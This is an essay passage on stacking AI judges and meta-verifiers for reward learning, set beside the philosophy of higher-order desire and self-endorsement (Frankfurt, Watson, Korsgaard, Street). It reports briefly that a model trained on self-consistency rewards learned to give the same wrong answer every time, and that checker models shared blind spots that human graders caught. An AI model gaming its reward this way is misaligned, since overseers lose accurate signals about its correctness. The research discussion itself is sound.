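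Kong and colleagues trained one verifier with a reward for the right verdict only, and another with a reward from the meta-verifier that also covered the explanation. They scored both on 94 new proofs using balanced F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid proofs and accuracy on invalid ones, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0. The verdict-only verifier scored 66.4 and the other 69.0, a gap that could easily be chance with so few proofs. Later changes helped more. Adding expert-labelled proofs, and repaired proofs as valid examples, raised the score to 79.1, and accepting a proof only if eight separate checks all passed raised it further to 82.1.

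Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, made a similar comparison without giving the reviewer any answers. They had a model mark each step of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and trained reward models on the marks. One set of marks came from a majority vote over 16 attempts. For another set, the same model then criticised the winning attempt and revised it. The researchers tested the reward models on solutions that human experts had annotated.

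| What the extra level was added to | Measure | Without it | With it | Who or what decided the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, self-rewarding | Win rate | 35.5% | 39.4% | GPT-4 |
| Kong and colleagues, training on verdicts | Balanced F1 | 66.4 | 69.0 | Experts |
| Rahman and colleagues, reward model that only marks steps | F1 | 66.6 | 66.9 | Experts |
| Rahman and colleagues, reward model that also explains its marks | F1 | 65.0 | 63.7 | Experts |

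The largest gain was measured by a model. In the tests that experts judged, the extra level made a small difference and in one case seems to have hurt. Rahman and colleagues found that criticising and revising a single attempt was better than leaving it alone, but their best results, 67.5 and 65.7, came from a vote on each step separately, with no criticism. As with the people who reviewed critiques of exam answers, much of the benefit seems to come from looking several times.

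*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, published by NVIDIA researchers in September 2026 (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues), uses meta-verification in one part of training and drops it in another. The researchers trained one version of their Nemotron model on about 415,000 worked examples, of which some 52,000 were meta-verifications. They trained another version by reinforcement learning, with a reward modelled on DeepSeek's, but removed the self-analysis term, so the generator earned reward only for its proofs. Their main experiments compare model versions and panels of verifiers, but not training with and without meta-verification, so the value of either choice is unclear.

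During the 2026 olympiad, their system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks by two versions of the model gave it full marks. On a test set of 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 checks to pass would have accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. A strict rule suits this system because a correct proof remains a candidate after being rejected, but accepting an incorrect one ends the search.

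Agreement among checkers can't remove an error they all share. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, yet three versions of Nemotron had each given it full marks all eight times they graded it. In the olympiad itself, official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42. Nemotron's own verifiers had estimated about 32, as had a separate panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both groups of models gave too much credit on the same two problems, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot. The estimates were only about two points too high, but the researchers discovered this because humans did the final grading.

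### What checks the top judge?

In the mathematical work, someone outside the stack of models can eventually check which judgements were right. Experts labelled the proofs and the analyses for DeepSeek, wrote the reference analyses for AdvancedMathBench, and graded the final proofs from both olympiad systems. In principle, a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can replace the experts. Meta-Rewarding had no such check during its training rounds, and its meta-judge became biased towards high scores.

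Meta-verification checks whether a reported fault exists and whether it justifies the score. In mathematics the two answers usually agree, because mathematicians share a standard by which a real gap counts against a proof, though they can disagree about how much detail a proof may leave out. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict about things like conventional omissions or notation. Experts could call these rejections mistakes because they had a common standard.

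Suppose a judge marks down Y, the warning about the business plan, for being blunt. A meta-judge can confirm that Y is blunt, but the raters disagree about whether bluntness should lower its score. On that question, the meta-judge can only apply a rule that someone has already chosen or add another opinion. Training it on expert labels, as DeepSeek did, would make its verdicts more consistent with those experts' judgements, including any dislike they have of blunt advice.

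Agreement among models is a poor substitute for an external check. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a system whenever its answer matched the most common one among its own 16 attempts. For a while this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but after 150 training steps performance collapsed, because the system had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The failure could be detected because the mathematics problems had an answer key. On questions without one, such as how to allocate kidneys, people could mistake this kind of consistency for a sign that the system had found the right answer.

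One response is to write down a precise standard first, which makes contested questions more like mathematical ones. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a paper from the company Superficial Labs, reports a test in which five people assessed 500 AI outputs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42 when they answered questions like "Is this good medical advice?" It rose to 0.73 when they were asked whether the advice recommended only approved drugs and flagged known risks, and to 0.98 when they ran a program that checked the rule and reported its result.

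The last figure mainly shows that people can report a program's output accurately. The rise in agreement from 0.42 to 0.73 is more informative, but the question also changed. Medical advice can recommend only approved drugs, flag every risk and still be bad for the patient. A precise standard gives a meta-judge something to check, which is useful when people already accept the standard. It doesn't help them decide whether to accept it, and Ball himself leaves matters of taste such as beauty and humour to preferences.

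There is little direct evidence on meta-judging for moral questions. The tests that Silva and colleagues describe cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and general conversation, but none is devoted to moral judgement. Meta-Rewarding comes closest because it uses everyday requests, many of which have no single right answer. Its judge agreed with human rankings no more at the end of training than at the start. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking models has limited value, partly because meta-judging mostly tests consistency rather than truth. They say human judgement remains essential for value-laden tasks. People can still dispute the final human judgement, though, and ask what supports it.

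## If approval needs approval, where does the chain end?

A judgement might get its support from the person who makes it, if she approves of judging that way. The rater of answer X, for example, enjoys its praise but wishes the praise didn't influence her. The wish seems to have more authority than the enjoyment, meaning that it represents her view when the two conflict. But the wish is also one of her attitudes, and she could disapprove of it too.

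### The regress and three ways out

Philosophers call this kind of problem a regress, a chain in which each judgement needs a further judgement to support it. For approval, the argument goes like this:

1. A first-order approval, such as liking answer X, has authority only if the person endorses it.
2. Her endorsement is itself an approval.
3. Whatever made the first approval need endorsement applies to approvals in general.
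4. So her endorsement has authority only if she endorses it as well, and so on for every further endorsement.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Someone could hold that endorsements need no endorsement of their own, but would then have to explain how endorsements differ from other approvals.

The chain of approval can stop somewhere, loop back on itself, or go on for ever. Because the argument leaves these three options open, it doesn't prove that no approval has authority. Philosophers face the same choice about reasons for belief, and they call the options foundationalism, coherentism and infinitism.

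Stopping looks arbitrary. If the rater's enjoyment needed support, it's unclear why her wish, or her opinion of her wish, should be exempt.

A circle of approval avoids this, but such circles form too easily to justify a standard on their own. A person who loves flattery may approve of loving it and think well of people who share that approval. Her attitudes support one another just as well as the attitudes of someone who hates flattery do. Some philosophers argue that self-endorsement can still justify a standard under the right conditions.

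An endless chain needs more approvals than anyone has. A defender could require only that the rater would endorse each level if asked, but by the fifth level few people could make sense of the question. An endless chain also has a logical problem. Suppose each approval has authority exactly when the next one does. In an endless chain or a circle, this condition holds whether all the approvals have authority or none do, so it can't settle which. If the chain stops, the others have authority exactly when the last approval does, but something other than endorsement has to determine whether the last one does.

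### Frankfurt's addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed an influential theory of endorsement in his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain first-order desire a second-order desire. Course notes from Pomona College describe his example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings so that he can understand his patients, but who doesn't want to take drugs. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, which is Frankfurt's term for a desire that a particular first-order desire move one to act.

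Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The other addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and counts small children and all non-human animals as wantons too. In his view, having second-order volitions makes someone a person, and a person's will is free when she can have the will she wants.

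The rater who dislikes her own taste for praise resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because she voted for X out of a desire she wishes had not moved her. If Frankfurt is right, a reward model trained only on her vote learns from that desire when it should learn from the one she wanted to act on.

### Are higher desires anything more than desires?

Gary Watson challenged this in his 1975 article *Free Agency*, asking whether someone could also be a wanton about her second-order desires. In *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, Rostbøll (2004) explains the worry that a person might simply find herself with a second-order volition, just as an addict finds himself with a craving, and that having a desire about another desire wouldn't make her any freer.

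In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, an essay in a student journal, Peeters (2016) points out that "higher" has two meanings here. A second-order desire is higher because it is about another desire, and Frankfurt also treats it as higher in authority. But being about another desire doesn't give it authority, just as a newspaper column about a law has no authority over that law. The rater's wish that praise didn't influence her may reflect her considered view of what advice is for, or a habit of self-reproach she picked up from a harsh employer.

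The objection leads back to the regress. If the rater's second-order desires conflict, a third-order desire could resolve the conflict, but it would have the same problem.

### Frankfurt's three replies

Frankfurt's 1971 article already proposed that the chain ends when a person identifies herself decisively with one of her desires. Watson called this arbitrary, since it seemed to mean only that the person refuses to continue the chain. Frankfurt later conceded that the idea had been "terribly obscure", but denied that it was arbitrary.

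In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compares commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could recheck the result endlessly. At some point she accepts it without reservation, because she believes that further accurate checks would give the same answer. Frankfurt argues that stopping there isn't arbitrary, because no conflict or doubt remains. A person can likewise decide in favour of a desire and so make it fully her own. He also recognises that a person's higher-order volitions can conflict with one another, and he calls someone without such conflicts wholehearted.

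This is a real improvement, because the person's expectation of convergence now gives her a reason to stop. But she may be wrong about what further reflection would show. The comparison with arithmetic also makes Frankfurt's position look stronger than it is. Accurate checks of a sum agree because the sum has a right answer that doesn't depend on what anyone has decided. If there is no such answer about her desires, it is hard to say what would make further reflection on them accurate.

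People can also make decisions they don't identify with, a problem Rostbøll takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The rater might decide to favour blunt answers from now on and then resent the decision. A decision is another mental event she can be for or against, so it can't by itself guarantee that the desire is hers.

The philosopher David Velleman raised a different worry, which Peeters recounts. Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman suggests that he became ill from trying to disown the hatred, rather than from the mixed feelings themselves, and disowning a feeling is roughly what Frankfurt prescribes. Frankfurt replied in 2002 that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas identification doesn't. That answers the comparison with Freud, but a disowned desire is still there. Similarly, raters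 will enjoy praise as much as before even if a panel removes every vote that praise influenced.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt dropped the idea that a decision ends the chain. Instead, the person must be satisfied with the endorsing desire, which means "simply having no interest in making changes". She doesn't have to judge that her desires are good or choose to keep them. On the resulting theory, as *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes it, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to lead her to action and has no aversion at any higher level to wanting this.

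The change is clever because the new condition requires only that she not object at any level, which is possible even for someone who has never thought beyond the second. Requiring her approval at every level would take endlessly many approvals. Step 1 of the regress argument is still true of first-order desires, but step 3 is false, because an endorsement needs only to be free of objections.

### Is the satisfied person a wanton?

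Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt has ended the regress by describing someone very like a wanton, who is passive because he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The satisfied person is passive too, since in Frankfurt's own account she may know that she could be better off without giving anything up and "simply does not care".

Frankfurt had tried to prevent this reading. He wrote that the lack of interest in change must be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of her own state. Rostbøll replies that if satisfaction requires her to evaluate her desires, she is taking a higher-order stance again, and someone can ask what gives that stance authority, but if it requires no stance, satisfaction is just something that happens to her.

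The charge is only partly fair. Frankfurt added satisfaction to his earlier theory, so the satisfied person still has second-order volitions, which the wanton lacks. She cares whether she acts on her taste for praise. She resembles the wanton only in having no attitude towards her highest-order desires, though that is where Watson said the problem lay.

Rostbøll's strongest case is a third addict, the willing one, who is glad to crave the drug. He would take it whether or not he approved, and he may approve only because he can't stop. In 1971 Frankfurt said that this man takes the drug of his own free will, but that his will is not free because he couldn't have had a different one. Rostbøll thinks Frankfurt's later theory can no longer explain what is wrong, because none of the addict's desires conflict.

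To tell whether such harmony means anything, Rostbøll borrows five conditions from the philosopher Richard Double. The person must know her own mental states, be willing to evaluate them critically, be intelligent enough to reason about them, have the power to change them, and be a single agent to whom the other four conditions apply. An addict fails the first condition if he believes he takes drugs purely by choice when he has adjusted his wishes to a craving he can't resist. Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but isn't sufficient, because how the person came to be satisfied also matters.

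These conditions are demanding, and each raises the question of how much is enough. But they usefully shift attention from whether a rater now objects to her own standards to whether she would have objected if she had known more, or if nobody had worn her down. The answer depends on her history and abilities, and another layer of approval will not reveal it.

### Why the second order?

David Lewis also used desires about desires, but to explain what it is for something to be valuable, in the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston). Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* explains Lewis's view that value is what we are ideally disposed to desire to desire. On this view, to value something is to desire to desire it, so the rater who wants to want blunt advice values it, even while she enjoys flattery. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under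 ideal conditions. The summary in a 1999 reprint of Lewis's paper lists what such a theory must explain, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

The definition helps explain why believing that something is good tends to move people. Someone who wants to want blunt advice already has some motive to seek it out. But Michael Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the definition picks a level of the hierarchy arbitrarily, since one could as well identify valuing with third-order or fourth-order desire. The choice matters whenever desires at different levels conflict, as they might for the rater with the harsh employer.

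| Order | Her attitude | What she values, if valuing is desire of this order |
|---|---|---|
| First | She wants praise | Praise |
| Second | She wants to want blunt advice instead | Blunt advice |
| Third | She wants to be rid of that wish and to be happy wanting praise | Praise |

A defender of the second order could answer that it is the lowest level at which a person can disapprove of what she wants, which is all we need to tell valuing from craving. That would explain why one level is too few, but not why two are enough for someone like this rater. The defender could instead choose the highest level at which a person actually has desires, which is the second for most people and the third for her. That choice isn't arbitrary, but it makes her values depend on how many questions she has asked so far, and Watson would want to know why the latest answer should overrule the earlier ones.

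PhilPapers' *Michael A. Smith* summarises a related complaint. People can be more or less certain that something matters, and can also think it matters more or less. The rater might be sure that politeness matters a little and half-convinced that honesty matters enormously. If valuing is desiring to desire, the strength of her second-order desire could represent her certainty, and the strength of the first-order desire she wants to have could represent importance. But there seems to be no reason to prefer this to the reverse.

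### Authority from judgement

Watson himself proposed that authority comes from evaluative judgement, a person's view of what is worth doing. When people deliberate, they usually ask which action is best, and only rarely which of their desires they would like to act on. Suppose a rater asks herself which assessment would serve the founder better and concludes that the warning would. Her judgement is about advice, and it conflicts with her taste for praise. It has authority because it is her view of what matters, and it doesn't need to be about her taste or stand above it in a hierarchy.

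In his part of the symposium, Smith argues that judging something desirable and wanting it must be connected directly. If her judgement could move her only with the help of a further desire to do what is worth doing, the regress would start again. People reach their desires partly by deliberating, so the further desire would have to rest on another judgement, that it is desirable to do what is desirable. If the original judgement couldn't move her, it is hard to see how this one could. The direct connection can fail when someone is depressed or exhausted, and Smith counts such failures as a kind of irrationality.

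So Watson's view avoids a regress of desires but not a regress of reasons, because anyone who judges that the warning is better can be wrong, and others can ask why she thinks so. Her answer will be another judgement. This regress is less troubling in one respect, because her reasons can include facts that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as the size of the market or what happened to similar companies. But if someone asks why it matters that the founder avoids ruin, such facts aren't enough, and she needs a principle.

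Smith illustrates the stakes with an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. During the siege of Leningrad, the citizens fought for their city because they loved it. If asked why they loved Leningrad and not Berlin, they could have said that they grew up there, and they would have had no reason to be embarrassed. It would make no sense for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. Smith thinks we regard justice differently. We think it merits our concern, and if we found that upbringing fully explained that concern, we could no longer claim that people who don't care about justice are making a mistake.

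He therefore looks for principles that any rational creature would accept. His example is that relieving someone's pain, if you can, is to that extent desirable. Such a principle would stop the chain, and he argues that stopping there needn't be arbitrary. People who say that 7 + 5 is 12 also ultimately rely on dispositions they take for granted, and nobody concludes from this that the rules of arithmetic are unjustified.

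This shows that a chain of reasons could end at a defensible point, but Smith doesn't claim to have proved that it does. He says that if no such principles are valid, moral judgements as we now understand them are strictly speaking false. Lewis was unconvinced by the appeal to reason. In a remark Smith quotes, he says it won't help "to juggle terms" by classifying a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality. The comparison with arithmetic is also weakest where raters disagree most, because people who get different sums can usually find the mistake, while a conflict of values may not involve one.

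### Her own attitude, or a good one?

Another objection to Watson is that a rater can judge the warning to be better advice and still side wholeheartedly with the praise, because she has had a bad week and would like to hear something nice. Her judgement shows what she thinks is best, but it doesn't seem to determine which attitude is fully hers.

What makes an attitude a person's own is a separate question from what makes its object good, though the two are easy to confuse. *Desires and Beliefs* notes that some philosophers use an account of ownership to explain freedom, and others use it to explain what a person values. Neither use shows that what she values is worth valuing. A swindler may be entirely satisfied with his greed and have no higher-order objection to it, so on Frankfurt's account the greed is his own. A hard-hearted man may feel a sudden impulse to help a stranger, be ashamed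 of it, and wish it gone. That impulse is good even though it isn't his own in Frankfurt's sense.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point in 1903 against the suggestion that "good" means what we desire to desire. Pigden traces that suggestion to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to a private society in 1897, and sets out Moore's reply as an argument with three premises:

1. Competent speakers can always sensibly ask whether things with some natural property, such as being what we desire to desire, are good.
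2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection, and then there is nothing left to ask.
3. Expressions with different meanings stand for different properties.

It follows that being good is not the same as being what we desire to desire. Philosophers later attacked the last two premises. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but stand for the same substance, which counts against premise 3. Premise 2 implies that a correct definition could never teach a competent speaker anything, so it rules out far more than Moore wanted. By 1989, Pigden says, Lewis could in good conscience defend a theory much like Russell's. Pigden thinks a repaired version of Moore's argument still defeats such a theory.

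We can keep the two questions apart without settling that dispute, because Lewis's own theory separates them. What a person values depends on her actual desires about her desires, while what is valuable depends on what we would value under ideal conditions. Lewis says explicitly that his theory doesn't make our opinions about value automatically true, so someone can value the wrong things even by his standard.

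The questions give a developer different targets. If a reward model should represent what a particular user stands for, her wish not to be flattered is strong evidence, and it may not matter whether the wish is wise. If the model should reward good advice, the same wish is evidence only to the extent that people's second thoughts about advice tend to be better than their first. The rater described by Ghafouri and colleagues, who consistently misread "helpful", could have endorsed her own reading at every level.

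### Three designs for reward learning

Developers who collect higher-order feedback face the same three options, because they also have to decide what happens after the latest review.

A final panel stops the chain. In the business-plan example, each panel reversed the verdict before it, so the result depends on which panel comes last. But a panel doesn't gain authority by coming last, just as a desire doesn't gain authority by being second-order. Watson's view suggests that a better reason to trust a panel is that its members are good judges of business plans. The experts who graded the mathematical proofs had this kind of authority, and they would still have had it if someone else had reviewed their grades.

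One version of this design follows Frankfurt's last reply and saves a great deal of reviewing by letting a rating stand unless somebody objects. But reviewers may stay silent because they agree, because they didn't notice the problem, or because they are tired of looking at ratings, and Double's conditions would treat these cases very differently. A developer who relies on silence needs a way to tell them apart, such as planting a few ratings known to be bad and counting how many draw an objection.

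If raters vouch for one another, the chain of approval becomes a circle. Suppose 60 raters enjoy praise and vouch only for one another, and 40 prefer blunt advice and do the same. The endorsements alone can't show which group to trust, and counting them favours the larger group, which amounts to repeating the original vote. A developer learns more when a rater vouches for someone in the other group, for example when a rater who likes praise says that a blunt colleague reads the plans more carefully than she does. Even then, raters may stop endorsing honestly once their endorsements count, as seems to have happened with ratings on Community Notes. Whether such a system settles on one set of trusted raters, and which one, is partly a mathematical question.

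The remaining design has no top level. The system treats every judgement as open to correction, including judgements about how to interpret corrections. It can act on its current best estimate and revise it when more feedback arrives, so it doesn't have to complete an endless series of reviews. This removes the need to choose a final authority, but the system still has to start with some way of interpreting feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply one.

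## Can a way of approving things approve of itself?

A person who loves flattery can easily approve of loving it, but some standards turn out to be bad when people judge them by those same standards. Passing this test may therefore count in a standard's favour. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a claim of this kind about morality at the end of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

### Hume's claim

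In Hume's theory, people call a trait a virtue because they feel approval when they consider it from what he calls a general point of view. They set their own interests aside and sympathise with the people around whoever has the trait. Kindness usually pleases those people, so it pleases the observer too. Hume calls this tendency to approve and disapprove the moral sense. It comes from sympathy, which people also approve of. So Hume concludes that the moral sense "must certainly acquire new force" when it reflects on itself, because it approves of its own source.

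Annette Baier, in *A Progress of Sentiments* (1991), reads the whole of Hume's *Treatise* as a search for some operation of the mind that can, in his phrase, "bear its own survey". Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, states the idea as a test in which a faculty's verdicts have authority if the faculty judges itself and its own workings favourably.

Hume thought that reasoning fails this test. The more someone reasons about whether her reasoning is reliable, the less sure she becomes. If each round of doubt multiplied her confidence by 0.95, it would fall below one half after 14 rounds and keep shrinking towards zero. The argument is questionable, because an estimate she doubts may turn out to be too low rather than too high. But on this reading, the argument explains why the first book of the *Treatise* ends in despair and the third ends in triumph.

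Korsgaard takes her answer to the objection that no faculty should judge its own case from Hume's predecessor Francis Hutcheson, who asked what else could judge it. We can assess our moral sense from its own standpoint, or from that of benevolence or self-interest, but outside all of these nothing looks good or bad. Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* takes the standpoint of self-interest and argues that kind and honest people tend to be happier. If he is right, we can approve of morality from the standpoint of self-interest as well as from its own. Korsgaard calls this broader check reflective endorsement. It is harder to pass than self-approval, because a person's other concerns can give them reasons to reject a faculty that they approve of from its own standpoint.

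Gill (1996), in *A Philosopher in his Closet*, doubts that Hume meant any of this as a justification. He thinks Hume was explaining how moral feelings arise, and that when Hume praises or condemns something, he points to the human ends it promotes or thwarts. Gill cites Hume's remarks, in his *History of England*, on sincere but dangerous fanatics. A fanatic can examine his own zeal and admire it, so anyone who condemns him should point to the harm he does. If Gill is right, the test comes more from Hume's readers than from Hume, and it needs a defense that doesn't rely on his authority.

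### A habit that fails

A hypothetical rater compares 20 pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and picks the warmer one 16 times. If she were choosing at random, the chance of her picking the warmer one at least 16 times would be below 1%. She had thought she was rewarding useful advice. When a researcher shows her the tally, she asks how well her habit serves founders, realises that it could make her choose pleasant praise over a warning they need, and disapproves of the habit.

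In this case, the standard she was following, "reward whatever pleases me", is bad by the standard she believes in. It also gives inconsistent results when she applies it to itself, because the result depends on how the researcher describes her habit. If he calls her a pushover for praise, she dislikes hearing it and the habit looks bad, but if he says she has a warm and generous eye, she enjoys hearing it and the habit looks fine.

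| Standard | What happens when people apply it to itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward whatever pleases the rater | The verdict changes with how someone describes the standard | Unstable |
| Accept only rules that an experiment has confirmed | No experiment has confirmed this rule | Fails |
| Reward whatever serves the user | It passes if raters who use it do serve the user | Depends on the facts |
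| Do whatever the handbook says | The handbook says to follow the handbook | Passes |

The third row could pass or fail. Suppose raters who aim at usefulness keep mistaking confident prose for useful prose, and would serve users better by working through a checklist. By the standard of usefulness, they should then use the checklist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called theories with this feature self-effacing. People who accept such a theory have a reason to stop consulting it, though the theory isn't contradictory. The fourth row passes whatever else the handbook contains.

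The rater also needed the tally to judge her way of rating. Before she saw it, she would have endorsed a method she only thought she was using. Korsgaard similarly asks whether people would still accept morality if they knew the true explanation of it. She mentions Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion, in the early eighteenth century, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Someone who came to believe this would have little reason to give up what she most wanted for the sake of virtue. So morality could fail Korsgaard's test, depending on where it comes from.

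### The lawyer and the second will

Korsgaard thinks Hume's version is incomplete because it endorses moral dispositions in general, while people have to act on particular occasions. Hume himself raised a related problem with the "sensible knave", who is honest except when he can cheat safely. Hume replies that the knave loses his peace of mind. Sympathy makes us see ourselves as others would see us, so the knave will feel some of the disgust others would feel if they knew he cheated.

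To show what is wrong with this, Korsgaard describes a more likeable knave. A lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers, she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy it without anyone knowing. The idea disgusts her, but she has read Hume and knows that her disgust is a response to the harm injustice usually does. This injustice would do only good, so she thinks the feeling is misplaced and would cure herself of it if she could. Guilt might still stop her, but Korsgaard counts that as a failure too, since the feeling would have power over her without having authority.

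The lawyer might decide to do whatever is most useful instead. But she can question that motive too, because in Hume's theory usefulness has no authority of its own either. Korsgaard concludes that people need to endorse the particular motive they act on each time. She thinks this is what Immanuel Kant meant by asking whether one could will one's maxim, the principle behind an action, as a law.

Gill doubts that the lawyer would waver. He borrows Simon Blackburn's example of an umpire who knows that the rules of a sport exist to keep games competitive. The umpire will still make a correct call that ruins a game, even if a wrong call would do only good. Gill also recalls Hume's comparison of virtue with colour. A person who learns that colours depend on the eye still finds the same paintings beautiful, and the lawyer could likewise keep disapproving after learning where her disapproval comes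 from. Gill is probably right about how people behave, but that doesn't settle whether the lawyer has a reason to produce the will. The umpire seems to have a reason to make the correct call, because applying the rules is his job.

That explanation resembles Korsgaard's own stopping point, which she calls practical identity. This is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend, a member of a religion or a psychiatrist. Each identity rules out some actions, which people express by saying they couldn't live with themselves if they did something. On this account, if being an honest lawyer matters to the lawyer, she can stop reflecting when she sees that an honest lawyer doesn't destroy wills, and the authority she obeys is that of her own mind.

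Korsgaard describes reflection as stepping back from a desire to ask whether it is a reason to act. Critics object that this account turns desires into foreign objects with no bearing on what a person should do. Pendlebury replies in *The Kantian's Desire* that desires may originate outside reason and still count in deliberation, because reason gives them their weight.

The bigger difficulty is that people have different identities. A knight whose identity is his reputation may feel that he must kill a man who has insulted him. Korsgaard accepts that this leaves "an element of relativism" at this stage of her argument, and tries to reduce it. Suppose someone insists that people can't live meaningful lives without ties to their own community. He is making a claim about all human beings, so he has begun to think of himself as one of them, an animal that needs such ties. If he treats that need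 as a source of reasons, he has endorsed a more general identity than the one he started with. This argument may work for someone who makes pleas on behalf of others, but a person could refuse to make any.

### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard (1999) imagines an "ideally coherent Caligula" in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. The Roman emperor Caligula was notorious for cruelty. Gibbard's imaginary version wants other people to suffer, makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and has no other desires that conflict with this one. He approves of his cruelty, approves of approving it, and values himself as a tormentor, so he appears to pass the tests that Hume's readers and Korsgaard propose.

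Kantians reply that this Caligula is impossible, because anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to the moral law. Sharon Street, who follows Hume, thinks he is possible. In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she argues that value is relative to the valuer, so a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own evaluative standpoint. On this view, Caligula has reason to torture people, and the rest of us have excellent reason to stop him because our reasons depend on our own standpoints. Street's view also doesn't excuse actual cruel people, who usually care about other things that their cruelty damages.

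Some characters who sound coherent are not. Street's title refers to a man, invented by Parfit, who cares about his pain in the normal way except that he doesn't mind any pain due on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that, on one of Street's readings, his preferences change at midnight, when he starts to regret the operation he arranged. His earlier and later selves then disagree, so no single standard approves of itself throughout the week. Checking a rater's standards on several days might expose a similar conflict, but it wouldn't expose one in Caligula, whose standards are the same every day.

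In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure defends a version of Street's position that gives more weight to the shared history in which values develop, and adds a coherence requirement to answer critics. History explains why few real people resemble Caligula, but a coherence requirement can't rule him out, because he is coherent by definition. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* finds a problem when Street's theory is applied to itself. Street says the theory is true from every possible standpoint, and the paper argues that this conflicts with her view that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint.

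Moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, say that coherence is not enough. They think Caligula is wrong about suffering in much the same way that a conspiracy theorist with consistent beliefs can be wrong about the world. Realism fits what most people believe about torture better than Street's view does, but it makes it harder to explain how anyone knows which values are right. Street compares the realist to someone who is sure of having won a lottery. If there are countless coherent standards and the true one doesn't depend on our attitudes, the realist has to explain why it would happen to be ours.

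Realists can answer that we give lottery tickets equal chances because we know how the draw works, but we have no such reason to give cruelty and kindness equal chances of being good. That seems right, but a realist who gives kindness better odds is relying on her own moral judgement, so her reasoning is circular, as Hume's was. Street's critics add that everyone has this problem, since nobody can defend reasoning without using it.

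### Making people's standards coherent

Real raters have the opposite problem from Caligula, because their judgements conflict. If what is valuable for someone depends on her own standpoint, it's unclear what is valuable for her when that standpoint contradicts itself, so she needs some way of making it consistent.

The best-known method is reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her judgements about particular cases and the principles she accepts. Where they conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until they fit together. For example, a rater may think the warning about the business plan is the better answer, but also accept the principle that raters should pick the answer a user would rather receive. She could keep the judgement and change the principle to "pick the answer that leaves the user better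 informed". Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, so that they don't just make their existing opinions consistent.

There is usually more than one way to remove a conflict. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of a man who believes three things:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
2. It is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
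3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of the three beliefs can be true together, but not all three. He can become consistent by giving much more to charity, by becoming callous about drowning children, or by deciding that distance matters. With five separate conflicts like this, there would be 3⁵ = 243 ways to resolve them by giving up one belief in each. Most of these would strike him as absurd, and his confidence in each belief narrows the choice further. But two people who start with the same three beliefs and slightly different confidence in them can reach opposite conclusions about charity, each consistent with the rest of what that person now believes.

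An alternative, related to Lewis's appeal to ideal conditions, is to ask what a better-informed version of the person would advise. Peter Railton developed an ideal-advisor theory in 1986 with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed, clear-thinking Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, which are easier to digest, so on this theory clear fluids are good for him. The theory concerns what the ideal self would want for the actual self because the two have different needs. For example, the actual Lonnie might need a doctor's opinion that the ideal Lonnie would have no use for.

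Ideal advisors are meant to know everything relevant, and critics doubt that this describes one definite person. In 1988 David Velleman pointed out that people can take in the same facts in different ways. The requirement of "full information" doesn't specify which way counts. A founder might learn about the risk of failure from a table of statistics or from an afternoon with a bankrupt shop owner, and the two experiences could leave her wanting different things.

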